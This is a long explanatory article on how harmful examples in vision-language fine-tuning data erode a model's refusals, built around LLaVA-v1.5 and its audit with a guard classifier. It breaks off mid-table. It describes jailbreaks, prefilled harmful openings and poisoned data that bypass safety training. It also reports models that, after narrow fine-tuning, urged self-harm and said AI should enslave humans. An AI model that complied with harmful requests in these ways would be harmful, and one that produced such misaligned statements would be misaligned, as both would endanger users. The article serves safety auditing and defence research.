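# Harmful data in vision-language instruction fine-tuning: how it makes models less safe and how to diagnose it

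## How a vision large language model is trained, and what counts as harmful training data

A vision large language model (VLLM), also called an LVLM, MLLM or VLM, is a language model with an image encoder attached, so users can ask it about pictures. Developers usually start from a text-only model that can already hold conversations, the base language model, and fine-tune it (continue its training) on example questions and answers, most of them about images. This step is called vision-language instruction fine-tuning. The base language model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Researchers call this tendency safety alignment, and developers normally want to keep it when they add images.

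In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) claimed that vision large language models lose much of the safety alignment of the language models inside them, and so comply with harmful requests more readily. They gave two reasons. Some of the instruction data is harmful, because it contains answers that an aligned assistant should not give. Fine-tuning also makes the model forget part of its earlier safety alignment, even when the examples are benign. Removing harmful examples does not prevent this forgetting, so anyone who trains or audits such a model needs to know how much each cause contributes to the loss.

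### The parts of the model

LLaVA-v1.5, an open model from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, is a good example because its developers used only public data and Zong and colleagues studied it. It has three parts. The image encoder, a pretrained network called CLIP, turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. A small projection layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna-v1.5, takes the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

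The first LLaVA used a simple linear projection, a single matrix W, as described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The encoder g turns an image X into Z = g(X), and the projection gives H = W·Z, where each vector in H has the same number of dimensions as a word vector. Version 1.5 replaced W with a two-layer network, as described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). In both versions, the language model uses the same weights to process a question about an image and a typed request for help with a burglary, so training on images can also change its answer to the typed request.

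### The two training stages

The first stage trains the projection layer to produce vectors that the language model can use. The training set has about 558,000 image-caption pairs, each presented as a request to describe the image briefly, with the caption as the answer. The developers freeze the image encoder and the language model and train only the projection. Text-only requests never pass through the projection, so this stage doesn't change how the model answers them, and any loss of refusals on plain text must arise later.

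The second stage, instruction fine-tuning, updates the projection and the language model while the encoder stays frozen. LLaVA-v1.5 is trained on one pass through about 665,000 examples in batches of 128, or roughly 5,200 weight updates. This takes about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with six for the first stage.

Both stages use the ordinary training objective of language models, next-token prediction. For an answer with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

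L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

The model receives the image, the question and the answer so far, and the loss is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer and the marker that ends it, but not the tokens of the question, which serve only as context.

A harmful example is a training item, with or without an image, whose *answer* complies with a harmful request or is itself harmful. Suppose an item asks how to forge a prescription. Training on a refusal makes the model more likely to refuse, while training on instructions makes it more likely to comply. Deleting every item with a harmful question would therefore also remove safety data, the examples that show the model refusing.

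### What the LLaVA-v1.5 instruction data contains

The paper on LLaVA-v1.5 lists ten sources:

| Source | Items | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 158,000 | Conversation, description and reasoning about images |
| Visual Genome | 86,000 | Short description or coordinates of an image region |
| VQAv2 | 83,000 | Word or phrase |
| OCRVQA | 80,000 | Word or phrase |
| GQA | 72,000 | Word or phrase |
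| A-OKVQA | 66,000 | Letter of a multiple-choice option |
| RefCOCO | 48,000 | Short description or coordinates of an image region |
| ShareGPT | 40,000 | Free conversation, text only |
| TextCaps | 22,000 | One-sentence caption |
| OKVQA | 9,000 | Word or phrase |
| Total (rounded) | 665,000 | |

The answer to about 70% of the items is a word, a letter, a caption or a set of coordinates. Such answers can be offensive, but they leave little room for instructions on committing a crime. Long free-form answers occur in LLaVA-Instruct and ShareGPT, which together hold 198,000 items, so these datasets are a sensible place to start an audit.

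The LLaVA developers made LLaVA-Instruct by giving a text-only model, GPT-4 or ChatGPT, the captions and object positions of ordinary photographs and asking it to write questions and answers about the photographs. This gave them some control over the subject matter. The ShareGPT data comes from a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and those people asked whatever they liked. Only 6% of the items come from ShareGPT, and those items have no images.

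Two data preparation choices matter to an auditor. Liu and colleagues merged all question-answer pairs about the same picture into one conversation, so a single item can hold several answers, any of which may be harmful. To save time, they also filled each batch with data from only one modality. The ShareGPT conversations are therefore grouped in about 310 text-only batches, with no image questions to dilute them.

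Newer open models use far more data. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an instruction set of 22 million samples, about 33 times as many as in LLaVA-v1.5. The set combines many existing datasets, and its categories include captions, charts and tables, code and mathematics, text in images, and science. None of the named categories is for safety data. Auditors can't read 22 million samples one by one, so they depend on automatic labels.

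Developers also differ in which weights they train. *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common practices: fine-tuning the language model and the projection, as in LLaVA-v1.5; the language model alone, as in Qwen2-VL; and every parameter, as in InternVL. All three change the language model, so any of them could weaken its refusals.

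### Where the base model's refusals come from

Fine-tuning can only remove refusals that the base language model already had, and base models learned to refuse in very different ways. Vicuna-v1.5 and Llama-2-Chat are convenient to compare because both were built from Llama 2, the pretrained model that Meta released in 2023. Llama-2-Chat is the base model of MiniGPT-v2, another VLLM.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained Llama-2-Chat to refuse harmful requests. Annotators first wrote prompts that might draw out unsafe behaviour, together with safe answers, and Meta added these to the ordinary fine-tuning data. After a few thousand such demonstrations, Meta moved to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared several answers to a risky prompt and chose the safest. Meta trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the language model to give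 answers that the second model scored highly. An early version of the model wrote a scam email on request, but the version trained with safety RLHF refused. The last step was context distillation, in which Meta put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the more careful answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the line.

Vicuna had no comparable safety training. Its developers fine-tuned Llama on ShareGPT conversations, about 70,000 for the first release (The Vicuna Team, 2023) and about 150,000 for version 1.5. They filtered out some inappropriate samples but warned that they had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a suite of test prompts for critical risks, lists Vicuna as having "no explicit safety steering". Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response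 in Large Language Models*, note that it relies solely on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. *TuCo* (2025) reports that Llama 2's tuning data included safety data, while Vicuna's developers tuned it only to follow instructions.

Vicuna still refuses some requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models phrase refusals, gives an example in which Vicuna-13B declines to insult someone because that "goes against my programming". This is probably because ShareGPT conversations include ChatGPT's refusals, and a model trained to reproduce ChatGPT's answers will reproduce those too.

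If so, the refusals of LLaVA-v1.5's base model came largely from the same website as the 40,000 text conversations used in LLaVA-v1.5's second training stage. Some harmful conversations may already have been in Vicuna's training data, in which case LLaVA-v1.5 was trained on them twice. The overlap is hard to check because the Vicuna Team said at the first release that it had no plan to publish its dataset. The base model also affects how to interpret a loss of safety. In MiniGPT-v2, such a loss means that fine-tuning weakened refusals Meta had trained deliberately and at length, whereas the refusals weakened in LLaVA-v1.5 were a by-product of imitation.

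### Terms for measuring and searching

The usual measure of lost safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Even a plainly worded harmful question counts as an attack. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing the scorer, the rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as an answer. Zong and colleagues mainly used a list of refusal phrases and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of them.

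The opposite error is a false refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often one that only sounds dangerous. Meta's developers tested for this with 210 borderline prompts, including a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and found that false refusals became more frequent as they added safety data. They did not count refusals of requests that the model was unable to carry out, such as joining a video call. Several 2023 models refused innocent questions because of a single word such as "kill", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though the problem has since become less prominent.

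Zong and colleagues also report an "ASR" for the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. This is the share of safe prompts that the model does not refuse, so a high value is good, unlike for harmful prompts. Subtracting it from 100% gives the rate of false refusals.

Auditors search a training set with a guard classifier, a model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built one by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. They used 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, keeping a quarter for evaluation. The classifier takes a list of risk categories, such as criminal planning or sexual content, followed by a conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories that apply. Auditors can also use the probability of that first word as a score to sort examples.

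Llama Guard can classify either the prompt or the response, and the two labels may differ. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the response is unsafe. For training data, the response's label matters more because the loss is computed only on the response. A *flagged* example is one that a classifier or reviewer has marked as harmful. Classifiers make mistakes, so a flagged example may be harmless, and some harmful examples go unflagged.

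In the second stage, full fine-tuning can change every weight in the language model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A, which are long and thin. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) used LoRA on LLaVA-v1.5. The model can still lose its refusals when W is fixed, because BA changes what the layer computes on every input, including harmful requests.

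### Four kinds of bad data

A "contaminated" training set can mean one that contains test questions, and the term is best reserved for that problem. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training can answer them from memory, which inflates its score, but the leaked items need not be harmful in any other way. Park and colleagues measure an item's contamination as the number of copies in the training data multiplied by the number of training passes over that data.

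Zong and colleagues' claim is about harmful examples that entered the training data by accident, either in transcripts that users had posted or in text that a language model had generated and no one had read closely. Llama Guard flagged 247 items in the LLaVA training data. Zong and colleagues say these include sexually explicit text, derogatory remarks about religions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

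An attacker may also plant harmful examples, which is called data poisoning. A planted example has the same effect on the loss as an accidental one with the same answer. Planted examples are harder to find, though, because an attacker can word them to get past a classifier or write them so that the model misbehaves only when a request contains a chosen phrase.

Harmless examples can weaken refusals too. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on even a small amount of text may compromise its safety alignment. Zong and colleagues cite this finding and set out to test whether benign image data does the same. A guard classifier can't filter out such examples by looking for harmful content, because they contain none. An auditor who removes every harmful item from the LLaVA-v1.5 mix will still retrain the model on hundreds of thousands of questions about photographs,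 and nearly all of these examples show the model doing what the user asked.

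## Why a small amount of harmful data can weaken refusals

The 247 items that Llama Guard flagged make up 0.04% of the LLaVA-v1.5 instruction data. If they were spread evenly across the roughly 5,200 training batches of 128 items each, about one batch in 21 would contain one. Yet Zong and colleagues concluded that harmful data contributed significantly to the loss of safety. The training loss and the way models learn to refuse explain how so few items could have this effect, but it is harder to show that they did at the proportion found in LLaVA's data.

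### How one harmful answer changes the model

In an invented example, the base language model receives a harmful request and gives a probability of 0.95 to "I" as the first token of its answer (the start of "I cannot help with that") and 0.02 to "Sure". A harmful training item pairs the same request with an answer that starts with "Sure". The loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. An ordinary token in a photo caption, to which the model already gives a probability of 0.6, has a loss of about 0.5. The harmful token therefore adds almost eight times as much to the loss as the caption token.

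Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The model computes a score zᵢ for every possible token and converts the scores to probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for any other token. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative. In the example, it pushes "Sure" up with a strength of 0.98 and "I" down with a strength of 0.95. It pushes the caption token up with a strength of only 0.4. The push on "Sure" is about two and a half times as strong as the push on the caption token, so the difference in loss overstates the difference in effect. But nearly all of the downward push from the harmful item falls on the one token that starts the refusal.

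In this example, repeating the harmful item three times makes "Sure" more likely than the refusal. If we treat the remaining tokens as a single alternative with probability 0.03, and move each score by exactly the strength of its push, the probability of "Sure" rises from 2% to 12% after one step, 40% after two and 66% after three. The second step raises it more than the first because the push stays near full strength while the refusal is ahead. Real training changes weights that all tokens share, and each step moves the scores far less than this, so the example illustrates the shape of the change but not its speed.

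Few of the other training examples counteract the harmful ones. To raise the probability of "I" again, an example has to show a refusal of a similar request, and a question about the colour of a bus does not do that. Some harmless examples may even make compliance more likely. Any refusals by ChatGPT in the ShareGPT conversations would counteract the harmful examples, and later updates to the same weights may also overwrite part of the change. Still, thousands of harmless captions do not cancel a harmful answer the way thousands of correct labels outweigh a wrong one, because the captions and the harmful answer respond to different questions.

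Long conversations also make up a larger share of the loss terms than of the training items. A harmful answer of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms to the loss, while a one-word answer contributes two at most.

However, a harmful item produces a large loss only if the model would otherwise have refused. Some of the flagged items contain jailbreaks, and if Vicuna already gives a compliant first token a probability of 0.7 after a jailbreak, the loss on that token is less than 0.4 and training on it changes little. The same applies to any ShareGPT conversation that Vicuna had already learned from. Some of the 247 items may therefore have had almost no effect on refusals, and a simple count doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

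### Why the first few tokens matter most

So far the example has followed only the first token, and a harmful answer has hundreds. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that the first few decide most of the outcome. They call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

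Safety training can make a harmful answer rare just by lowering the probability of its first token. If it does, the model remains just as able to continue the answer after that token, so fine-tuning only has to restore the first token's probability.

A model can look safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal, because text that begins as a refusal naturally continues as one. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the pretrained Llama 2 model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot".

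Conversely, the aligned model rarely answers these instructions, but it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Qi and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the aligned and pretrained models' probability distributions differ at each position of a harmful answer. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

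They argue that standard safety training does not push models to learn safety beyond the opening words of an answer. People who write example answers do not begin with a partial harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it has written itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful openings that would be penalized. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current language models as shallow, so the problem is not limited to the 2023 models on which Qi and colleagues ran most of their tests.

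In the experiment most relevant to harmful training data, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer, in batches of 64. The loss and the gradient were both largest at the first few tokens, as expected from the invented example. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the peak value Liu and colleagues used for LLaVA-v1.5.

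This does not yet show that the early tokens cause the damage, because training changed the later ones as well. Qi and colleagues tested the point by changing the loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could not move far from those of the original model. Their version multiplies the usual gradient at position t by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), where Δₜ = log p_original(xₜ) − log p_new(xₜ)

and σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the two models are identical, so Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1. As the new model gives the training token a higher probability than the original did, the weight falls, and it falls faster when βₜ is large. Suppose the probability has grown tenfold. With β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is 0.02 and learning at that position has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, the value from the sixth token on, the weight is still 0.89.

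The model could therefore learn nearly everything in each harmful answer except its opening. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss. For a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. These results are good evidence that changes to the opening tokens account for most of the lost refusals, at least when the harmful data is concentrated and the base model has had thorough safety training.

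Another of their results suggests that shallowness does not explain everything. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal, mixed with harmless instructions. This made the alignment deeper, and after five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in only 2.8% of cases. Further training on harmful examples could still undo its refusals, although the attack success rate was lower than for the original model in several of the tests. Deeper alignment raises the amount of harmful data needed but does not remove the danger, because training on a harmful answer makes refusal less likely at every position, including the later ones.

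These numbers may not hold for LLaVA, because Qi and colleagues tested only text-only models and did not include Vicuna. Vicuna's refusals may be at least as shallow as those of Llama-2-Chat, because training a model to imitate example answers gives it no practice in recovering from a harmful start.

### Whether refusals disappear or only come later

A model that starts to answer harmful requests may still be able to recognise them as harmful. If it can, the harmful data has suppressed its refusals, and a small intervention might restore them. If it can't, the developer has to teach it to recognise harmful requests again.

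In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe what they call delayed safety awareness. They gave harmful queries to two open VLLMs and recorded where in the answer any refusal or warning appeared. When they allowed longer answers, the refusals and warnings shifted towards the end, so a model would produce the harmful content and then point out the risk. They suggest this happens because a model tends to continue an answer the way it began, and because the harmful content of an image becomes easier to recognise once the model has described it in words.

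They also trained a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors that they insert while the model generates text, without changing its weights. They report that it substantially reduced attack success on three VLLMs, including LLaVA-v1.5. This suggests that LLaVA-v1.5 kept some ability to refuse despite the harmful items in its training data. But the soft prompt was trained on safe responses, so some of that apparent ability could have come from the prompt.

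Studies of text-only models' internal states provide similar evidence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a half-finished answer, then reads the model's internal state at that point. As a harmful answer gets longer, a simple linear classifier can use this state to distinguish it from a harmless one more and more easily. The model's internal state can therefore carry a clear signal of harm while the model continues to comply.

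An auditor needs to know whether training on harmful data makes a model less likely to refuse partway through an answer, but neither study compares these later refusals before and after such training. Tang and colleagues used jailbreaks, which don't change the weights. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a model fine-tuned on harmful data and the original, and found that the two differed mostly at the first tokens and much less at later ones. This doesn't show that the later refusals survived, because the measurement used answers written by the fine-tuned model, many of which were harmful. The original model was also likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun, so the similarity at later tokens may mean only that neither model often refused partway through.

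Delayed refusals create a problem for scoring. A rule that searches for refusal phrases anywhere in an answer will count a late refusal as a success, even if the harmful instructions came first.

### Whether harmful answers on one subject affect others

The flagged LLaVA items cover sexual content, religion, drug abuse and jailbreaks, while the safety tests cover many other subjects. The first-token argument gives a reason to expect harmful data to weaken refusals on those subjects too, because refusals on different subjects start with the same few words and depend on the same weights.

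Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the effects can be even wider. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned language models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that these models encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans. Experts surveyed by Betley and colleagues before publication did not expect this behavior.

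A model with emergent misalignment produces harmful content in reply to harmless questions, while a model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. A model can have either problem without the other, and the attack success rate measures only the loss of refusals.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect stronger and easier to study. With three new datasets, they produced small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and in a model with only half a billion parameters. It appeared both with full fine-tuning and with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, which shows that very few trained parameters can change behaviour broadly.

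The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers test for it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that Betley and colleagues had found misaligned answers from GPT-4o 20% of the time on a selected set of questions but only 5.7% on others. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also studied realignment, in which a little further training seems to restore good behaviour quickly. Most of that recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. An apparent change in values can therefore come partly from a change in style, which matters when a paper reports damage or recovery on a single score.

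In these studies, harmful data usually made up all or a large part of the training set. The results show that harmful examples can have broad effects, but not that a few hundred among 665,000 would.

### Experiments that vary the dose

In a dose experiment, researchers train the same model several times with different amounts of harmful data. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes one on text-only models. The researchers added harmful question-answer pairs to ordinary task data, such as summaries and database queries, and measured how often the resulting models gave harmful answers. The rate kept rising with the number of harmful pairs, and at 1,500 pairs it was above 50% for every model and dataset. Fine-tuning on the task data alone also raised the rate, from 11.7% to 21.3% for Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% for Qwen 7B, so a dose experiment needs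 a run with no harmful data to show how much of the change is due to that data.

The researchers also tried filtering the 1,500 pairs before training. The best filter, based on GPT-4o, left 392, which could still damage the model's alignment. Llama Guard flagged fewer examples than that in the much larger LLaVA training set.

Other studies start with high shares of harmful data. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares defences for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model when 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the training data is harmful. The lowest share is about 135 times the share that Llama Guard flagged in LLaVA. This range suits research on attacks, but an auditor studying accidental contamination has to extrapolate far below it.

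Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, ran a dose experiment on Gemma3-4B, a Google VLLM that already accepts images and has been trained for helpfulness and safety. LLaVA, by contrast, starts from a text-only model that learns about images while it trains on the harmful data.

Gulati and Raval built a dataset of about 1,800 pictures of faces, each with a prejudiced question, a harmful answer and a safe answer. In one example, the question is whether a man is likely to be involved in drug smuggling, given his style and ethnicity. The harmful answer is yes, with invented evidence from the picture, and the safe answer is a refusal to judge him by his appearance. Other models wrote the questions and answers, and the photographs came from UTKFace, a public collection of more than 20,000 labelled faces.

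The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-4B with LoRA on 1,500 of these items, for one pass in batches of four. In one series of runs, every item was harmful and they varied the LoRA rank from 8 to 256. In another, they varied the share of harmful items and used harmless ones for the rest.

Gulati and Raval tested the fine-tuned model on ordinary questions unrelated to faces or race. One set had 250 questions about everyday photographs, drawn from the LLaVA instruction data. The other had 150 text-only prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The model answered each question three times, and GLM-4.6V, a vision-language model, scored each answer for misalignment from 0 (no problem) to 100 (catastrophic). The published figures are averages of the worst of the three scores for each question.

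| Model | Questions with images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B before fine-tuning | 1.37 | not stated |
| 10% harmful items | 39.12 | not stated |
| 100% harmful items, rank 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| 100% harmful items, rank 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |
| 100% harmful items, rank 256 | 71.38 | not stated |

If the dose figures are right, the first 10% of harmful data causes more than half of the damage. Gulati and Raval describe the relationship between dose and damage as sublinear and conclude that even a little harmful data can seriously compromise a model.

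The key number is doubtful, though, because the paper gives 39.12 ± 1.51 both for the run with 10% harmful data and for the run at rank 8 with only harmful data. Two separate training runs are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both the average and the margin of error, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake. A later version of the paper still has both. The text doesn't show which is wrong, because the paper repeats the 10% result in its prose and a figure caption, and the rank 8 result in several passages. The claim about small amounts of harmful data relies on the doubtful figure, so it needs confirmation from the authors or a repeat of the experiment. The comparison between the untouched model and the fully harmful run at rank 128 is unaffected.

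Taking the worst of three answers shows what a model is capable of, but it raises every misalignment score. Averaging the three lowers the score of the fully harmful run at rank 128 from 70.71 to 55.23, although the trend across ranks stays the same. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher range when in doubt and to treat a false description of an image as a sign of misalignment. In one example, the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture, and the judge gave this a 95. Part of the score may therefore reflect a decline in the model's ability to describe images. Most importantly, the test questions were harmless, so the score measures emergent misalignment and provides little direct evidence about refusals.

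### What the image tests and the recovery tests add

The model scores 41.19 on text alone and 70.71 with images. The gap is wider at rank 8, where the scores are 1.19 and 39.12, so testing that model on text alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Gulati and Raval suggest that text-only safety tests may substantially underestimate the damage to a VLLM.

This gap may have a simpler explanation than a special weakness in vision, though it is still a good reason to test with images. Every training item had an image, so questions with images resembled the training data more closely. The two test sets also differed in their questions, and only the image set could reveal false descriptions. If harmful data does the most damage on prompts in the same format, LLaVA could even show the opposite gap, because its ShareGPT items have no images. Asking the same questions with and without an image,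 after training separately on image data and text-only data, would separate these possibilities.

Gulati and Raval also looked at the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer. They collected them into a matrix, one row per prompt, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of its variation. With singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the share explained by the first k directions is

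ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where r is the number of directions in all. The first ten directions explained 60 to 70%. In the image encoder, fewer than five accounted for most of the variation. They conclude that the misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace, meaning that a few directions out of thousands contain most of it.

The calculation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it uses the activations of the fine-tuned model, not the difference between them and the original model's activations. Activations on similar questions may be concentrated in a few directions in any model, including a safe one. The same measurement on Gemma3-4B before fine-tuning would show how much of the concentration is new.

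Their steering experiment does use the difference between the models. They averaged the change in activations that fine-tuning caused at a given layer, then subtracted a multiple of this average while the model wrote its answers. At layer 20, the score fell from 70.71 to 50.36 at the strongest setting they tried, and adding the same direction instead raised it to 79.17. At layer 25, the score rose back to 69.09 at the strongest setting, probably because the answers became less coherent. A single direction therefore influences the behaviour, but most of the score remains after it is subtracted.

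Further fine-tuning worked better. Gulati and Raval trained the damaged model on about 2,000 safe items on an unrelated subject, and its score fell to 40.79, still far above the original 1.37. This partial recovery without any examples about faces could mean that the original behaviour was still partly there. It could also reflect a change in style like the one Rao and colleagues found. A comparison with safe answers matched for length would help to tell these explanations apart.

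### How these doses compare with LLaVA's

Ten per cent of 1,500 items is 150, which is fewer than the 247 flagged in LLaVA but about 270 times larger as a share of the training data. Whether to compare counts or shares depends on how harmful and harmless items interact during training.

Batch size partly explains why a small amount of harmful data can weaken refusals. Each update follows the average gradient of its batch, so one harmful item has a quarter of the weight in an update in Gulati and Raval's experiment, but less than 1% in LLaVA. Dividing the number of times the model sees a harmful item by the batch size gives a rough equivalent in fully harmful batches.

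| Training run | Harmful items seen | Share of data | Batch size | Equivalent harmful batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, flagged items | 247 | 0.04% | 128 | 1.9 |
| Qi and colleagues, two updates | 128 | 100% | 64 | 2 |
| Qi and colleagues, six updates | 384 | 100% | 64 | 6 |
| Gulati and Raval, 10% harmful | 150 | 10% | 4 | 37.5 |
| Gulati and Raval, all harmful | 1,500 | 100% | 4 | 375 |

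By this measure, LLaVA's dose is close to the two updates that raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 22.4%. Gulati and Raval's 10% run used a dose about 20 times larger and a learning rate ten times LLaVA's peak, although learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), which studies harmless examples chosen for their bad effects, likewise reports much greater harm with smaller batches. Gulati and Raval's result is therefore weaker evidence about LLaVA than the similar item counts suggest.

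The match with Qi and colleagues is only a rough guide. Their harmful updates came one after another, whereas LLaVA's harmful items were mixed with harmless ones over a long run, so later training could overwrite their effects. Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily after a short warm-up, so an item near the end of training had much less effect than one seen when the rate was near its peak. They also used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This makes a harmful item's effect depend on the other items in its batch and in nearby batches, so adding up the effects of separate batches is no longer exact.

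Because of how Liu and colleagues formed batches, the harmful items could be more concentrated in some batches than the overall 0.04% implies. If most of them are in the ShareGPT conversations, they fall in about 310 text-only batches, an average of nearly one per batch. They would then make up about 0.6% of the conversations, which is still far below the shares in the experiments above, but these batches most resemble a typed request for help with a crime.

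*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) indicates that, in deliberate poisoning, the number of planted items can matter more than their proportion of the data. Harmful items included by accident are less uniform, so the same may not hold for them.

A dose experiment on LLaVA would avoid most of this extrapolation. Each run would use the original training recipe and the instruction data with the flagged items removed, then 0, 25, 247 or 2,470 harmful conversations added back. A run takes about 20 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so all four would take a little over three days. Repeating each run with different random seeds would take longer but may be necessary, because at a dose this small the differences between seeds could easily be as large as the effect.

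## Measuring whether the model is less safe than the language model it was built on

An auditor has to test both the VLLM and its base language model, because an ASR of 26.5% could mean either that fine-tuning did serious damage or that the base model already answered about a quarter of the harmful prompts. Zong and colleagues gave the same text prompts, without images, to each VLLM and its base model, so that differences in the answers would reflect how fine-tuning had changed the language model.

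### The paired text test

The auditor needs the VLLM and the exact language model it was fine-tuned from. The auditor gives both models the same prompts in the same chat format, with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). At temperature 0, each model picks the most probable token at every step, so the answers involve no random sampling. Zong and colleagues used this setting and capped each answer at 256 tokens. Saving every answer is worthwhile because a second scorer may disagree with the first.

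Differences in system prompts can distort the comparison between a VLLM and its base model. Zong and colleagues used a model's default system prompt if it had one, and otherwise a standard prompt that asks for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", so the two models could receive different instructions. If the base model's default prompt asks for safe answers and the VLLM's prompt does not, some of the measured loss of safety will come from the prompt. Using the same system prompt for both models avoids this.

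Comparing a VLLM with the wrong base model causes a bigger problem. Developers often release a pretrained version of a language model and a chat version with safety training, and a VLLM can start from either. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, tested both kinds of VLLM with 630 harmful text prompts. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them, and the VLLM Qwen2.5-VL to 1.0%. But Qwen2.5-VL started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, so it must have learned its refusals separately, and the comparison can't show whether image training weakened them. Bagel, which also generates images, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave unsafe answers to 46.3%. A recent VLLM can therefore be as safe on text as a chat model of the same family, but it can also be much less safe.

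Zong and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each made up of a vision-language model and the language model it was built on. AdvBench is a set of plainly harmful instructions. They ran it once as written and once with an added instruction to begin the reply by agreeing, to test whether the model would still refuse. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. All the attack success rates (ASRs) below come from refusal-phrase matching.

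| Model | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench ASR under pressure to agree | XSTest unsafe prompts answered | XSTest safe prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 3.28% | 69.42% | 9.5% | 74.0% | 48.55% |
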